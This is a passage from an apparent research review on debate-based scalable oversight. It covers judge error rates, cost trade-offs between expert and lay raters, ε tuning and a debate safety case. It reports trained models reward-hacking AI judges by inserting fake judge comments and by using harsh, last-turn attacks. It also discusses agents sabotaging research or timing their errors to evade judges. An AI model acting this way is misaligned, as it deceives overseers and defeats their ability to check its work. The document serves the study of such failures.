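Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain of two percentage points is small, and the statistics somewhat overstate its certainty because they treat several solutions to one problem as independent. After accuracy peaked, it fell in the baseline as the reward kept rising, but with debate it held up through many further steps of training. This matters more than the gain because a team without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so it can't stop training there.

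The baseline model learned some crude tricks, such as inserting comments written as if by the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written responses shrank from around 3,000 words to 500. Using eight votes per solution averaged out much of the judge's randomness, but the model still exploited the judge's systematic errors. Comparing two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, didn't help either, because the model learned to exploit comparisons faster than single verdicts.

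Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the data and found that the ability to earn reward from the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, systematic errors would be especially dangerous, because a model could discover one on a few questions and use it on all the others.

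### When the opponent hacks the judge

A critic that is rewarded when the judge rejects a solution can also hack the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until he won on almost every problem, whether Alice was right or wrong. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave him less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless designers restrict the players. In one prompt, they told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training he rarely conceded.

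Training a critic to persuade a judge of the truth is also hard. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. It improved much more slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict.

Wells and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to debate competition mathematics before a weaker judge, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One debater, Alice, proposed solutions, and the other, Bob, criticized them. Alice's accuracy rose during training and ended between the levels reached by training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. Bob had learned to attack every solution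 in harsh and emotive language. Sometimes he agreed with Alice at first, then attacked her solution in the final turn, when she could no longer reply. The same decline happened more slowly with a stronger judge.

Alice can improve while the judge gets worse, as long as her right solutions still win more often than her wrong ones. Suppose that 80% of her solutions are right, and that Bob's attacks lead the judge to reject 90% of right solutions and 99% of wrong ones. The judge then misjudges about 72% of her solutions, but she still wins ten times as often when she is right, so training can push her in the right direction. Irving's guarantee, by contrast, requires the error rate itself to stay within ε. A debate can therefore train Alice well and still be unreliable for checking whether a particular answer is correct.

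The result comes from a single training run per method, and Wells and colleagues say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. Although the two teams' findings appear to differ, both saw unrestricted critics exploit a weak judge, and Kenton and colleagues found a restriction that largely prevented it. Neither team had debaters divide a claim into smaller ones, so the experiments don't test the protocols that have formal guarantees.

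### How much does a critic help the judge?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the verdicts an AI judge would give as a reward, but did not train any model on them. They tested five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. In three of the pairs, the verdicts were more accurate when a critic, who was free to agree with the proposed answer, took part than when the proposer defended its answer alone, and the judge accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no clear difference.

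The successful pairs differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test for both conditions before training. The developer would still need to test again during training, because a critic trained to win may become less honest.

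Lowering the judge's initial error rate doesn't give much protection by itself. If a critic halves the share of outputs that the judge gets wrong, doubling n in best-of-n selection restores the original bound. The critic has to keep exposing mistakes as selection pressure increases, and there is some evidence that it can. Arcadia Alignment asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for many solutions to programming problems and selected the ones that a weaker judge preferred. As the number of solutions to choose from increased from one to 20, the judge's approval went up and accuracy went down. When each solution came with a critique, accuracy went up instead. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference. The tests covered only a few dozen questions, and on one set of visual puzzles selection improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

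*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* limits each agent's optimisation with quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring share of the options. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth makes no option more than ten times as frequent, so κ is at most 10. With a fixed judge, a single adviser's results got worse as the agent became more capable, while debate's stayed level. But debate barely beat averaging the same judge's verdicts over randomly masked images. When the judge also learned from the agents' behaviour, debate and a single adviser did about equally well. This suggests that some of debate's advantage comes from making a fixed judge harder to exploit, and that retraining the judge might achieve much the same.

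### Would a mixed jury be harder to fool?

Designers can also replace one judge with several different ones, so that a bad output has to mislead most of them to be chosen. Suppose five judges are each wrong about 10% of outputs, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority is wrong about only 0.9%. Choosing the best of 16 outputs could still raise that to about 13%, because selection favors the rare outputs that mislead at least three judges. If all five also share a false belief that covers 5% of outputs, the majority is wrong about at least 5%, and choosing the best of 16 could raise that to 56% or more.

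AI judges share many mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates the correlation between judges' errors in juries made up of one kind of model, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. On one test, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax juries. By the usual formula for correlated votes, five Qwen3 judges provide about as much information as 1.05 independent judges at best, and five MiniMax judges as much as 1.4. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) note in *CyclicJudge* that collecting more material for the judges to assess doesn't remove these biases.

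A critic can have the same blind spots as the judge. Elasky and colleagues paired each judge with a critic model from the same developer. A commenter on their post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, suggested that such a critic might miss the same errors as the judge. The researchers replied that they thought this was likely and planned to test it.

### From AI judges to people

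None of these training experiments used human judges, and the evidence on how people compare with AI judges is mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges did better than AI judges under every protocol tested. Two years later, Carro and colleagues found that their AI judges were more accurate than their human judges. People would probably notice a solution falsely presented as the judge's own writing, but they would be less likely to notice when a fluent argument depends on a misconception they share.

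There is some direct evidence that people are vulnerable too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and others, 2025), cited by Kenton and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed outputs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that, without any training, rhetoric aimed at human biases shifted the judgements of 369 participants by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it.

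Developers may rarely train a system directly against people. Wells and colleagues expect them to use an AI judge, trained on a small number of human verdicts, because people are too slow. This adds the AI judge's errors to the human ones. If people are wrong about 1% of outputs, and the AI judge disagrees with them on another 2%, the starting error rate could be 3%. Choosing the best of 16 outputs could then raise it to about 39%, even if a test of the human judges had correctly measured their error rate as 1%.

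## When is it worth paying for expert judgement?

Irving's first answer to Wei Dai, in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is to spend more on expertise and time. Experts can lower e by replacing the usual judges, or help measure it by checking a sample of those judges' answers. Both are expensive, and a crowd of cheap judges sometimes does better.

### Fifty lay judges or one expert

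In an invented example, a lay judgement on a yes-or-no question costs $2 and is wrong 20% of the time, while an expert judgement costs $100 and is wrong 5% of the time. For the price of one expert judgement, designers can buy 50 lay judgements and take the majority. If the lay judges err independently, their majority is wrong on about two questions in a million, even counting ties as mistakes.

Now suppose that lay judges share half of their errors. On 10% of questions they all hold the same false belief, and they make their other mistakes independently. Adding more lay judges then cannot bring the error rate below 10%, so the expert is the better choice.

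| Who answers | Cost | Error rate if lay errors are independent | Error rate if lay judges share half their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lay judge | $2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 lay judges | $6 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 7 lay judges | $14 | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| 50 lay judges | $100 | 0.0002% | 10% |
| 1 expert | $100 | 5% | 5% |

If an expert is wrong 5% of the time and each lay rater is wrong 20% of the time, the expert is more accurate than a lay crowd of any size when the lay raters share more than a quarter of their errors. Adding raters doesn't remove shared errors, and a quarter of 20% is 5%, so the crowd would still be wrong more often than the expert.

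Putting an expert on a panel with lay judges can waste the expert's knowledge, because the lay judges can outvote the expert. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) works out when a majority vote of three judges of unequal ability is more accurate than the best judge alone. In the example, the expert and two lay judges together are right 94.4% of the time, slightly less often than the expert alone.

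Paying more per answer can also make the whole debate cheaper. In Li and colleagues' protocol with one level and a ρ of 4, an honest Alice judged by experts loses at most 5% of runs and a lying Alice loses at least 20%, so about 50 runs, costing $5,000, are enough to tell them apart. With panels of seven lay judges who share half their errors, the two rates are 10.4% and 14.6%, and telling them apart takes about 640 runs and $9,000. If the lay judges err independently, the same panels need only about 35 runs, costing $500.

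A two-level debate requires an error rate below 3.1%. One expert can't meet that requirement, and neither can any number of lay judges who share the same errors. Three experts could meet it for $300 a question, but only if they err independently.

These prices are realistic for some tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) paid online raters $15 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, $2 buys eight minutes. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) estimates that tutors for mathematics competitions charge $45 to $100 an hour. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that the professional tasks used to test AI systems in *GDPval* (2025) take an expert 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. At the tutors' rates, a review of that length would cost $82 to $182.

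The expert's 5% error rate may be optimistic. When experts compared the same pieces of work for *GDPval*, they agreed only 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, the experts were wrong at least 14.5% of the time on average, though some of the disagreement may be a matter of taste. An automated grader, which was faster and cheaper, agreed with the experts 66% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

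### Experts as auditors

Suppose experts review 100 lay answers for $10,000 and disagree with ten. If the answers are a random sample from μ, the disagreement rate across all questions is probably between about 5% and 17%. This isn't yet the lay error rate, because the experts are also wrong 5% of the time.

If the disagreement rate is 10%, the middle figure, the lay error rate could be from 5% to 15%, depending on how many of the experts' mistakes the lay judges share. It is 5% if the experts' mistakes all fall on questions that the lay judges got right, because those mistakes account for half of the disagreements. It is 15% if the lay judges make all the same mistakes as the experts, because shared mistakes produce no disagreement. Allowing for the small sample as well widens the range to between almost zero and about 22%.

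Reviewing more answers reduces only the sampling error. About 860 reviews, costing $86,000, would be enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within two percentage points, but the experts' own mistakes would still add five points of uncertainty in each direction. An audit by these experts can show that lay judges are too unreliable for an ε of 3%, but not that they are reliable enough, because the two groups may share mistakes.

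Experts can more easily find out whether lay judges make the same errors as one another. They should do this by checking unanimous answers, because the questions on which lay judges split would reveal none of the shared errors. If errors are independent, seven lay judges almost never agree on a wrong answer, so experts would dispute 5% of unanimous answers, through their own mistakes. If the judges share half their errors, about 20% of their unanimous answers are wrong, and experts who don't hold the same false beliefs would dispute about 23%. Fifty reviews, for $5,000, would usually be enough to distinguish these cases and help the designers decide whether to spend the rest of their money on votes or on expertise.

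### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

Training labels often don't need to be as accurate as a final verdict, because a model can learn a pattern from many examples even if some labels are wrong. Sheng and colleagues studied when it is better to label the same example again than to label a new one. They took 12 standard datasets, flipped some correct labels at random to imitate careless labellers, and trained simple classifiers on the results. In one dataset, relabelling helped more when labellers were right 60% of the time and there were 100 examples to start with. New examples helped more when labellers were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 examples.

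Choosing which examples to relabel also improved accuracy. When labellers were right 60% of the time, giving every example the same number of labels gave an average accuracy of 73.7%. Concentrating on examples where both the labels and the classifier left the answer uncertain raised it to 79.5%. A cruder rule, which relabelled the examples whose labels were most evenly divided, used most of the labels on a few examples and never relabelled those whose labels agreed but were wrong. Sheng and colleagues generated all their errors independently and expected real labellers to make correlated ones, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that come from shared beliefs.

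Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, asked how to divide a budget between cheap labels and good ones. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and of a weak label at $0.10, in a made-up currency. A small language model with half a billion parameters produced the weak labels. They then trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, to answer two-choice questions. The best division depended on the budget:

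| Budget | Share of labels that were weak in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

At $257, the best mix spends roughly half the money on each kind of label. A small budget buys too few correct labels to teach the model much, while weak labels at least improve it somewhat. Once the model has learned what it can from weak labels, additional money is better spent on correct ones. With enough money for thousands of correct labels, weak ones are no longer useful.

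Larger models seem to need fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a general knowledge test after training on ten correct examples. Mallen and Belrose think this kind of training mostly draws out knowledge a model already has, which would explain why a few examples are enough. If that is right, paying experts for a small number of careful labels makes more sense as models improve. But a small model's mistakes may not resemble those of people, and Mallen and Belrose didn't test whether any mix of labels achieves accuracy above 99%. They are also unsure how far their results apply to questions that human experts find hard.

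Later work treats similar choices as budgeting problems. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed budget between cheap preferences over AI-generated answers and more expensive true answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) builds a reward model by first buying some human labels, then using them to guide an AI labeller that often costs 10 to 100 times less. This saves a lot of human work, but a misconception in the human labels could spread to the AI's labels.

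### Sending only some questions to experts

Experts are worth most on the questions that cheaper judges get wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2015), in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers*, give the example of medical images that either a physician or a less experienced resident could label. Their algorithm tracks all the classifiers that fit the labels collected so far, and gets a new label for an image only when these classifiers disagree about it. A separate classifier then predicts whether the resident would label the image differently from the physician. If so, the physician labels it, and otherwise the resident does.

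If the separate classifier predicts a difference where there is none, it wastes some of the physician's time. If it misses a difference, a wrong label enters the data, and enough of these will bias the final result however much data the algorithm collects. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore limit the missed differences first, then minimise the number of questions for the physician. They prove that the method saves expert labels if, for example, the resident agrees with the physician on some of the borderline images, though in the worst case it saves none. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes a strong assumption about how predictable the differences are, and its algorithm works without being given the cheap labeller's accuracy in advance.

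Suppose that, in the earlier example, panels of seven lay judges answer every question and a rule sends 30% of the questions on to an expert, at an average cost of $44 a question. If those 30% include nine-tenths of the panels' mistakes, and experts are wrong on 5% of the questions they receive, the final error rate is about 2.5%. This is more accurate than asking an expert every time and costs less than half as much. If the 30% include only half of the mistakes, the error rate is 6.7%, and asking an expert every time would be more accurate.

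Designers can also choose among experts. In a simulation in *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), a system that chose which teacher to question earned more reward than one that questioned a random teacher. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses the conversation and the teacher together. The method in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) favours comparisons that are informative and cheap, but gives every comparison a minimum chance of going to a human. Such a minimum is useful for oversight because designers can't find out that they were wrong to trust certain answers if they never check them.

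### Dividing the work between people and AI raters

An AI system can be the cheap judge, with people as the more expensive one. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI rater and online participants check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those judgements that matched its most common verdict.

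The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences, which made up only 15% of the total, and AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones, though a range of other cut-offs also helped.

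Shi and colleagues tried to extend this to other safety tasks, including spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three raters, deciding by plurality vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of all items, the raters were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78%.

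Nobody has that knowledge, and the methods they tested for choosing between the two answers were poor substitutes. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters, even the method that did best on the test items was 0.3 percentage points less accurate on average than the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone. Jain and colleagues may have done better because they trained their rater for a single task, where its confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

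Using an AI's confidence to decide what people check also means they never see the answers it is confidently wrong about. When 50 runs of the same model share an error, their agreement hides it, just as agreement among judges hid shared errors in the lay panels. Having people check a random sample of the confident answers would catch some of these errors but reduce the savings.

### Giving raters an AI assistant

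Designers can also try to make cheap judges more accurate by giving them AI help. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on her team's work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described the hope that ordinary raters with an AI fact-checker could match human experts. The main danger is over-reliance, where people do worse with a mistaken assistant than they would alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who get a persuasive explanation along with the answer might always defer to the AI, which would leave little point in having them.

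Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of an AI assistant on the sentences their AI rater was unsure about. Individuals without an assistant were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's hidden verdict was correct, and didn't fall where it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was correct, but lowered it below the unaided level where the AI was wrong, so there was no clear overall gain. Another version, which resembled a one-round debate, showed people the AI's arguments for both verdicts. This didn't make them over-rely on the AI, but it didn't help them.

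Overall accuracy was 91.3% when groups of raters who had seen the evidence judged the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest, compared with 89.3% with unaided groups. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the aided raters worked later and some had taken part before. In a third round, the combination with unaided groups reached 90.3%, and seeing the evidence no longer helped. Showing experienced raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

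Shi and colleagues found a more worrying pattern with an assistant that offered raters up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons for each. Overall accuracy was 61.7% with the assistant and 62.5% without it, but on questions that the Sonnet model got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When the assistant's preferred answer was wrong and another on its list was right, raters seldom picked the right one, even though they didn't know which answer the assistant preferred. A second assistant divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5% with this assistant, but raters were also worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. The study wasn't designed to prove that the assistants caused these changes, and on some factual questions the assistants couldn't search the web, although the comparison models could.

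Assistance can therefore improve each judge and still make a panel worse. Suppose an assistant lowers the lay judges' error rate in the earlier example from 20% to 15%, but they now all make the assistant's mistakes. A large panel that was wrong 10% of the time is now wrong 15% of the time, and extra votes no longer help. Before paying for an assistant, designers should test people on questions the assistant gets wrong, because higher average accuracy can hide these shared mistakes.

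### Can money settle every question?

Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that the main use of scalable oversight is to save human time. He thinks an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which people could understand given enough time, is a more important case than the one researchers often imagine, in which an AI does something too subtle for anyone to understand. For instance, an agent might submit thousands of changes to a company's software, and an engineer could check any one of them for a hidden security flaw but wouldn't have time to check them all. Better oversight methods would let people judge equally well in less time, or better in the same time.

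On this view, designers have to decide how much to spend on each action. With $200,000 for 10,000 actions, they can buy ten lay judgements on every action, or an expert's judgement on one in five. Experts who check a random fifth of the actions will see about ten instances of a harmful change that the AI makes 50 times, but they have an 80% chance of missing a disastrous change that it makes only once. Shlegeris expects the early AI systems that pose serious risks to be not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a review that used the project's whole budget, but quite plausible that it would escape the review each action gets.

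He also suggests that developers may eventually train powerful models on far fewer, far more expensive labels than they use today, which fits Mallen and Belrose's results. But paying more for labels doesn't remove delays. If experts take days to review a risky action, the agent may have to wait, and training works less well when labels arrive late.

In the discussion below the post, a defender of the argument explains that reviewers don't have to know the best answer, only understand the problem well enough to tell how good the AI's answer is. This makes it affordable to get expert judgement on many more questions. Another commenter agrees with the quantitative view and calls doubly-efficient debate its purest example, but says obfuscated arguments bring back difficulties of a different kind.

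Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be too subtle to judge on any budget, and Dai's objection concerns questions like these. For example, experts can't establish whether a training method will keep a much more capable future system honest, because that system doesn't exist. They can study smaller systems and argue about the likely differences, but adding more experts might not help if they all share the same mistaken assumption. Suppose experts all lean towards the wrong answer on 4% of questions. A panel of 100 would cost $10,000 a question, and its error rate would still exceed an ε of 3%. Designers could decide not to rely on AI advice about such questions, but in a debate about something else, Alice may still split her claim into sub-claims that depend on the answers.

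## What if the tolerance is set by what keeps AI useful?

When no affordable panel can show that judges' errors are rare enough, designers still have to choose a value for ε. Irving's second answer to Wei Dai, in the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, is to base that value on how useful the AI system remains. Designers choose a field where they want an AI system's help, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the work starts to get worse, and then lower it a little.

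A higher ε is safer but blocks more claims, so designers who follow the rule set ε as high as they can while keeping the AI useful. This may give them more safety than they need or much less, because the rule doesn't depend on how often the judges are wrong.

Irving says the option "isn't amazing", but he expects developers to set other safety parameters the same way when stricter settings make AI less capable. One example might be the sensitivity of a monitor that halts an AI agent's suspicious actions, since a more sensitive monitor also interrupts more legitimate work.

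### A worked example

A safety team relies on three arguments. Each depends on 100 equally weighted human answers and succeeds if more than half support it. The team counts errors separately for each argument, so Bob may overturn a share ε of each argument's 100 answers.

| Answers in favour | Withstands error rates below | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 8% | ε = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | passes | passes | passes | passes |
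| 60% | 10% | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 52% | 2% | passes | fails | fails | fails |

When the team raises ε from 1% to 5%, the third argument fails, but the team can manage without it. At 15% the second argument fails too, and the work stalls. The team tries lower values, finds that the second argument also fails at 10%, and settles on 8%.

Suppose the judges are wrong on 12% of the second argument's questions. If all 12 mistakes are wrong approvals, only 48 answers support the claim, and it is false. The argument passes anyway, because Bob's eight rewrites only lower the count from 60 to 52. The claim could also be true, if the mistakes were wrong rejections. The team sees 60 approvals in either case, as it would if the judges had made no mistakes.

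The rule can also be too strict. If the judges are wrong on only 1% of the third argument's questions, at least 51 answers really support it, and the team has rejected a sound argument.

The value of ε at which work breaks down depends partly on how hard the debaters have looked for robust arguments. Alice has no reason to look for an argument with 70% support while 60% is enough to win. If the team retrains the debaters at each new value of ε, she may find better evidence for some claims that failed at first. A team that raises ε without retraining will probably stop raising it too early.

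### The case for tuning

Developers won't adopt a protocol that blocks nearly everything. If safety called for an ε of 25%, all three arguments would fail, and a developer under pressure might use the AI system's conclusions without the protocol. Using the protocol with an ε of 8% would be better than not using it at all.

How much better depends on what designers believe about e. If they think e is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20%, an ε of 8% has a 40% chance of being high enough, and an ε of 1% has only a 5% chance.

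Some protection also remains when e is higher than ε. A false claim with 50 real supporters out of 100 needs one wrong approval to win with no tolerance, but nine at an ε of 8%. Debaters trained to win will look for questions that produce all nine wrong approvals, but they won't always find them.

This argument assumes that developers would otherwise use the AI system with less protection. If they would instead leave the question to people, or use the system only for work that someone can check, a protocol with too low an ε could make things worse by giving them a reason to trust the system.

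### The case against

Irving's guarantee holds only if e is no larger than ε, and tuning ε provides no evidence about e. The team in the example chose ε based on how much support its arguments had, so it would have chosen 8% whether its judges were excellent or terrible.

Tuning may even push ε in the wrong direction, because the people who decide whether work is progressing can mistake false findings for real ones. If raising ε blocks 20 findings, ten of them false, a team that doesn't know which ten are false will record 20 lost findings and conclude that the higher setting blocks too much useful work. A low ε therefore looks more productive when it lets more false findings through.

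This makes safety research difficult to tune on. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated alignment research to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and warn that people could combine even correct results into overconfident safety assessments. A bad result in chip design eventually leads to a chip that doesn't work, but people may discover a mistake in an argument that a future AI system will be safe only after deploying the system.

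Bowkis and colleagues also note, in the forum version of their paper, that debate and similar methods lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. The worked example treats 100 answers as 100 separate chances to be wrong. But if 30 of the 60 favourable answers come from experiments that share one measurement technique, and the judges wrongly trust that technique, a single misconception could produce 30 errors. No ε under which the team's second argument still holds would protect against that.

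Competition makes the problem worse. A rival that sets ε at 1% can use all three arguments, while the team at 8% can use two. The rival appears to get 50% more results, and the team may decide that 8% is holding it back, even though its judges have not improved. If the team then drops to 1%, neither developer gains an advantage, and both have less protection.

### Adding evidence about errors

Tuning would be much easier to defend with independent evidence about e. Designers could then check that ε is high enough to cover the errors and low enough to keep the AI useful. If experts' checks show that e is below 5%, and work continues normally with ε up to 8%, designers can choose any value in between. If e could be as high as 12%, no value of ε meets both requirements. Designers would then have to get better judgements, find stronger arguments, or not use the protocol for that kind of question.

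Even disagreement between judges can show that an error tolerance is too low. If two judges disagree on 20% of an argument's yes-or-no questions, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more, so a tolerance of 8% is too low for that judge.

Designers could also tune the tolerance on claims whose truth they know, which would show how many false claims each setting blocks as well as how many true ones. With 100 true claims and 100 false ones, they might find that raising the tolerance from 5% to 10% blocks 10 more true claims and 30 more false ones. The results might not carry over to claims that nobody can check, where judges probably make more mistakes.

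It would help to decide beforehand how much progress is enough. Otherwise designers can redefine "starting to break" every time a rival moves faster.

### Limiting what the remaining errors can do

Designers who can't be sure that ε is high enough can restrict the AI system to settings where a few mistakes do little harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Irving wrote with Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Benjamin Hilton, takes this approach. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this paper, the system is a research agent inside an AI company, and the main danger is that it sabotages research, for example by faking results.

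The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong outputs only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays below a set limit during deployment.
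4. At that error rate, it can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The paper also uses ε, but for the limit on the agent's own error rate, not the share of wrong human answers that a protocol withstands.

Human accuracy matters most for the second claim, which requires that the human judges' systematic errors stay within some bound and that the AI judge imitating them during training adds few of its own. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training. To show that systematic errors are limited, they suggest running trial debates in fields like mathematics, where answers can be checked against the truth. They acknowledge that the results may not apply in other fields, and that checking for known biases would miss unknown ones. They also don't specify what level of systematic error is "low enough".

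The first claim also depends on human accuracy, though less directly. Buhl and colleagues worry that an agent might avoid certain well-rewarded strategies so that training can't reinforce them, and they want evidence that it has explored them all. But if judges reward the wrong things, an agent that explores thoroughly will find more ways to exploit their mistakes.

To support the third claim, the developer puts each of the agent's answers and actions through debate during deployment and regularly retrains the agent on the results. This counters changes in behaviour when the agent meets new kinds of work, but it doesn't correct the judges' systematic errors, since the reward still comes from their judgements.

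The mathematics shows the same limit. Let D be the most damage that one decision can do, k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and r the agent's error rate at the end of its initial training. Buhl and colleagues suggest that, over T decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system could be at most proportional to

D k √T + D r T.

The first term is the loss from adapting to new work, and it shrinks per decision as T grows. The second is the loss from mistakes that training leaves in place, and it stays at D × r per decision. If the developer retrains every ten decisions and r is 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. After that the second is larger, so further gains have to come from better judgements or from reducing the damage a single decision can do.

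The fourth claim addresses that damage. Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the judges will fail, so they assume that every error does as much harm as possible. The developer then has to show that sabotage would take more bad actions than the agent can get away with before the reset.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million. But an agent could also average 1% by taking 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues consider this possibility, since an agent that wants to cause harm might save its errors for cases where the judges can't catch them. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run as well as on the average.

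Working backwards from the harm in this way would let designers base the required accuracy on safety instead of usefulness. If 30 bad actions in 1,000 are enough for sabotage, the agent's error rate has to stay below 3% in every run. Designers still need a formula that converts this limit into an acceptable error rate for the human judges.

The developer also puts the finished paper through several debates and uses it only if it passes all of them. This catches false claims that would get through one debate by luck, but not those that rest on a false belief the judges share.

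Some restrictions in the sketch openly reduce usefulness. The agent does not handle questions that involve value judgements, partly because people are likely to be less biased about technical ones. The debate protocol also returns no answer when an argument is too fragile for it. Designers following Irving's tuning rule might instead lower ε until such an argument passed.

All this applies only where no single error is catastrophic. In high-stakes settings, one mistake could cause catastrophic harm before retraining corrected it, so the third and fourth claims fail. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition. They find it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about more serious matters, which would leave mostly harmless errors, but they offer no evidence for this. They also say current techniques don't support a strong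 safety case of this kind.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more generally that alignment researchers have tended to write safety cases as justifications after development, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly escapes this criticism because it also covers training and deployment, but the criticism would apply to an ε that designers chose for its usefulness and defended afterwards.

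### A safety commitment that depends on competitors

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tied some of its safety commitments to what its competitors do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. That commitment didn't depend on other companies.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The new policy includes three commitments linked to competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could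 automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
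| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

For debate, a policy like this might commit a developer to an ε of 15% while it was clearly ahead, or if all its rivals used 15%. If one close rival used 5%, the developer would no longer have to keep to 15%. As with Irving's rule, the level of protection would depend on something other than how often the judges are wrong. But rivals can also raise the developer's standard under this policy, whereas under Irving's rule they matter only through the pressure to be more useful.

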